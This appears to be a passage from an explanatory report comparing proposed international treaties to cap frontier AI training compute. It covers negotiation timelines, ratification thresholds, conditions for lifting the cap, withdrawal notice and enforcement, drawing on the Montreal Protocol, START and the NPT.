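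The Montreal figure understates how long a treaty takes to negotiate, because UNEP had been working on ozone since 1977 and the delegates already had a framework convention. Even during talks as short as Montreal's, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about tenfold. Over the time the biological treaty took, it would fall about 1,400-fold, although the trend may not last that long. A numerical limit that diplomats chose at the start would be out of date before the treaty took effect, so they would do better to agree on a method for setting it.

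A deal between two countries can also be slow. According to If Anyone Builds It, the START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks between Washington and Moscow. Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, but the two ratifying states might have no frontier AI. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by requiring ratification by states that accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

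MIRI also sets out a staged route that begins with joint declarations, then moves to advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate a cap only after that. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 would fit into the early stages. This sequence could build trust, but AI would keep improving in the meantime.

### How the limits would end

A cap on AI should end, or at least rise, once developers can build more powerful systems safely. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets a test for this, so he compares possible conditions for relaxing a cap. In the table, "accuracy" means how well a condition tracks the real danger.

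| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

No condition for lifting the cap is both highly accurate and easy to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress on safety is what matters, but experts disagree about how to measure it. Requiring a period without incidents could lift the cap too early, because models under the cap might be harmless when larger ones would not be, or too late, because someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident.

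Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. He compares this to the Vienna Convention on ozone, which also postponed the hard decisions, although his treaty would impose limits from the start.

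This arrangement is weak if the parties disagree, because a government that wanted the cap gone could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to expire. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a fixed term to end could spend it preparing to expand. If research had continued at the threefold rate during the cap, capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended. MIRI proposes a treaty of unlimited duration, which has the opposite problem, because either superpower could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed.

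The proposals also differ on how much notice a state must give before leaving. Finke suggests four months, Miotti six and MIRI twelve. MIRI's draft would also require that state to destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or move them abroad, before leaving. MIRI admits in its commentary that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and a state determined to build superintelligence might likewise keep its chips. As a last resort, the draft lets parties sabotage or bomb the data centres of a state that is trying to build superintelligence. That threat would be hard to believe against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.
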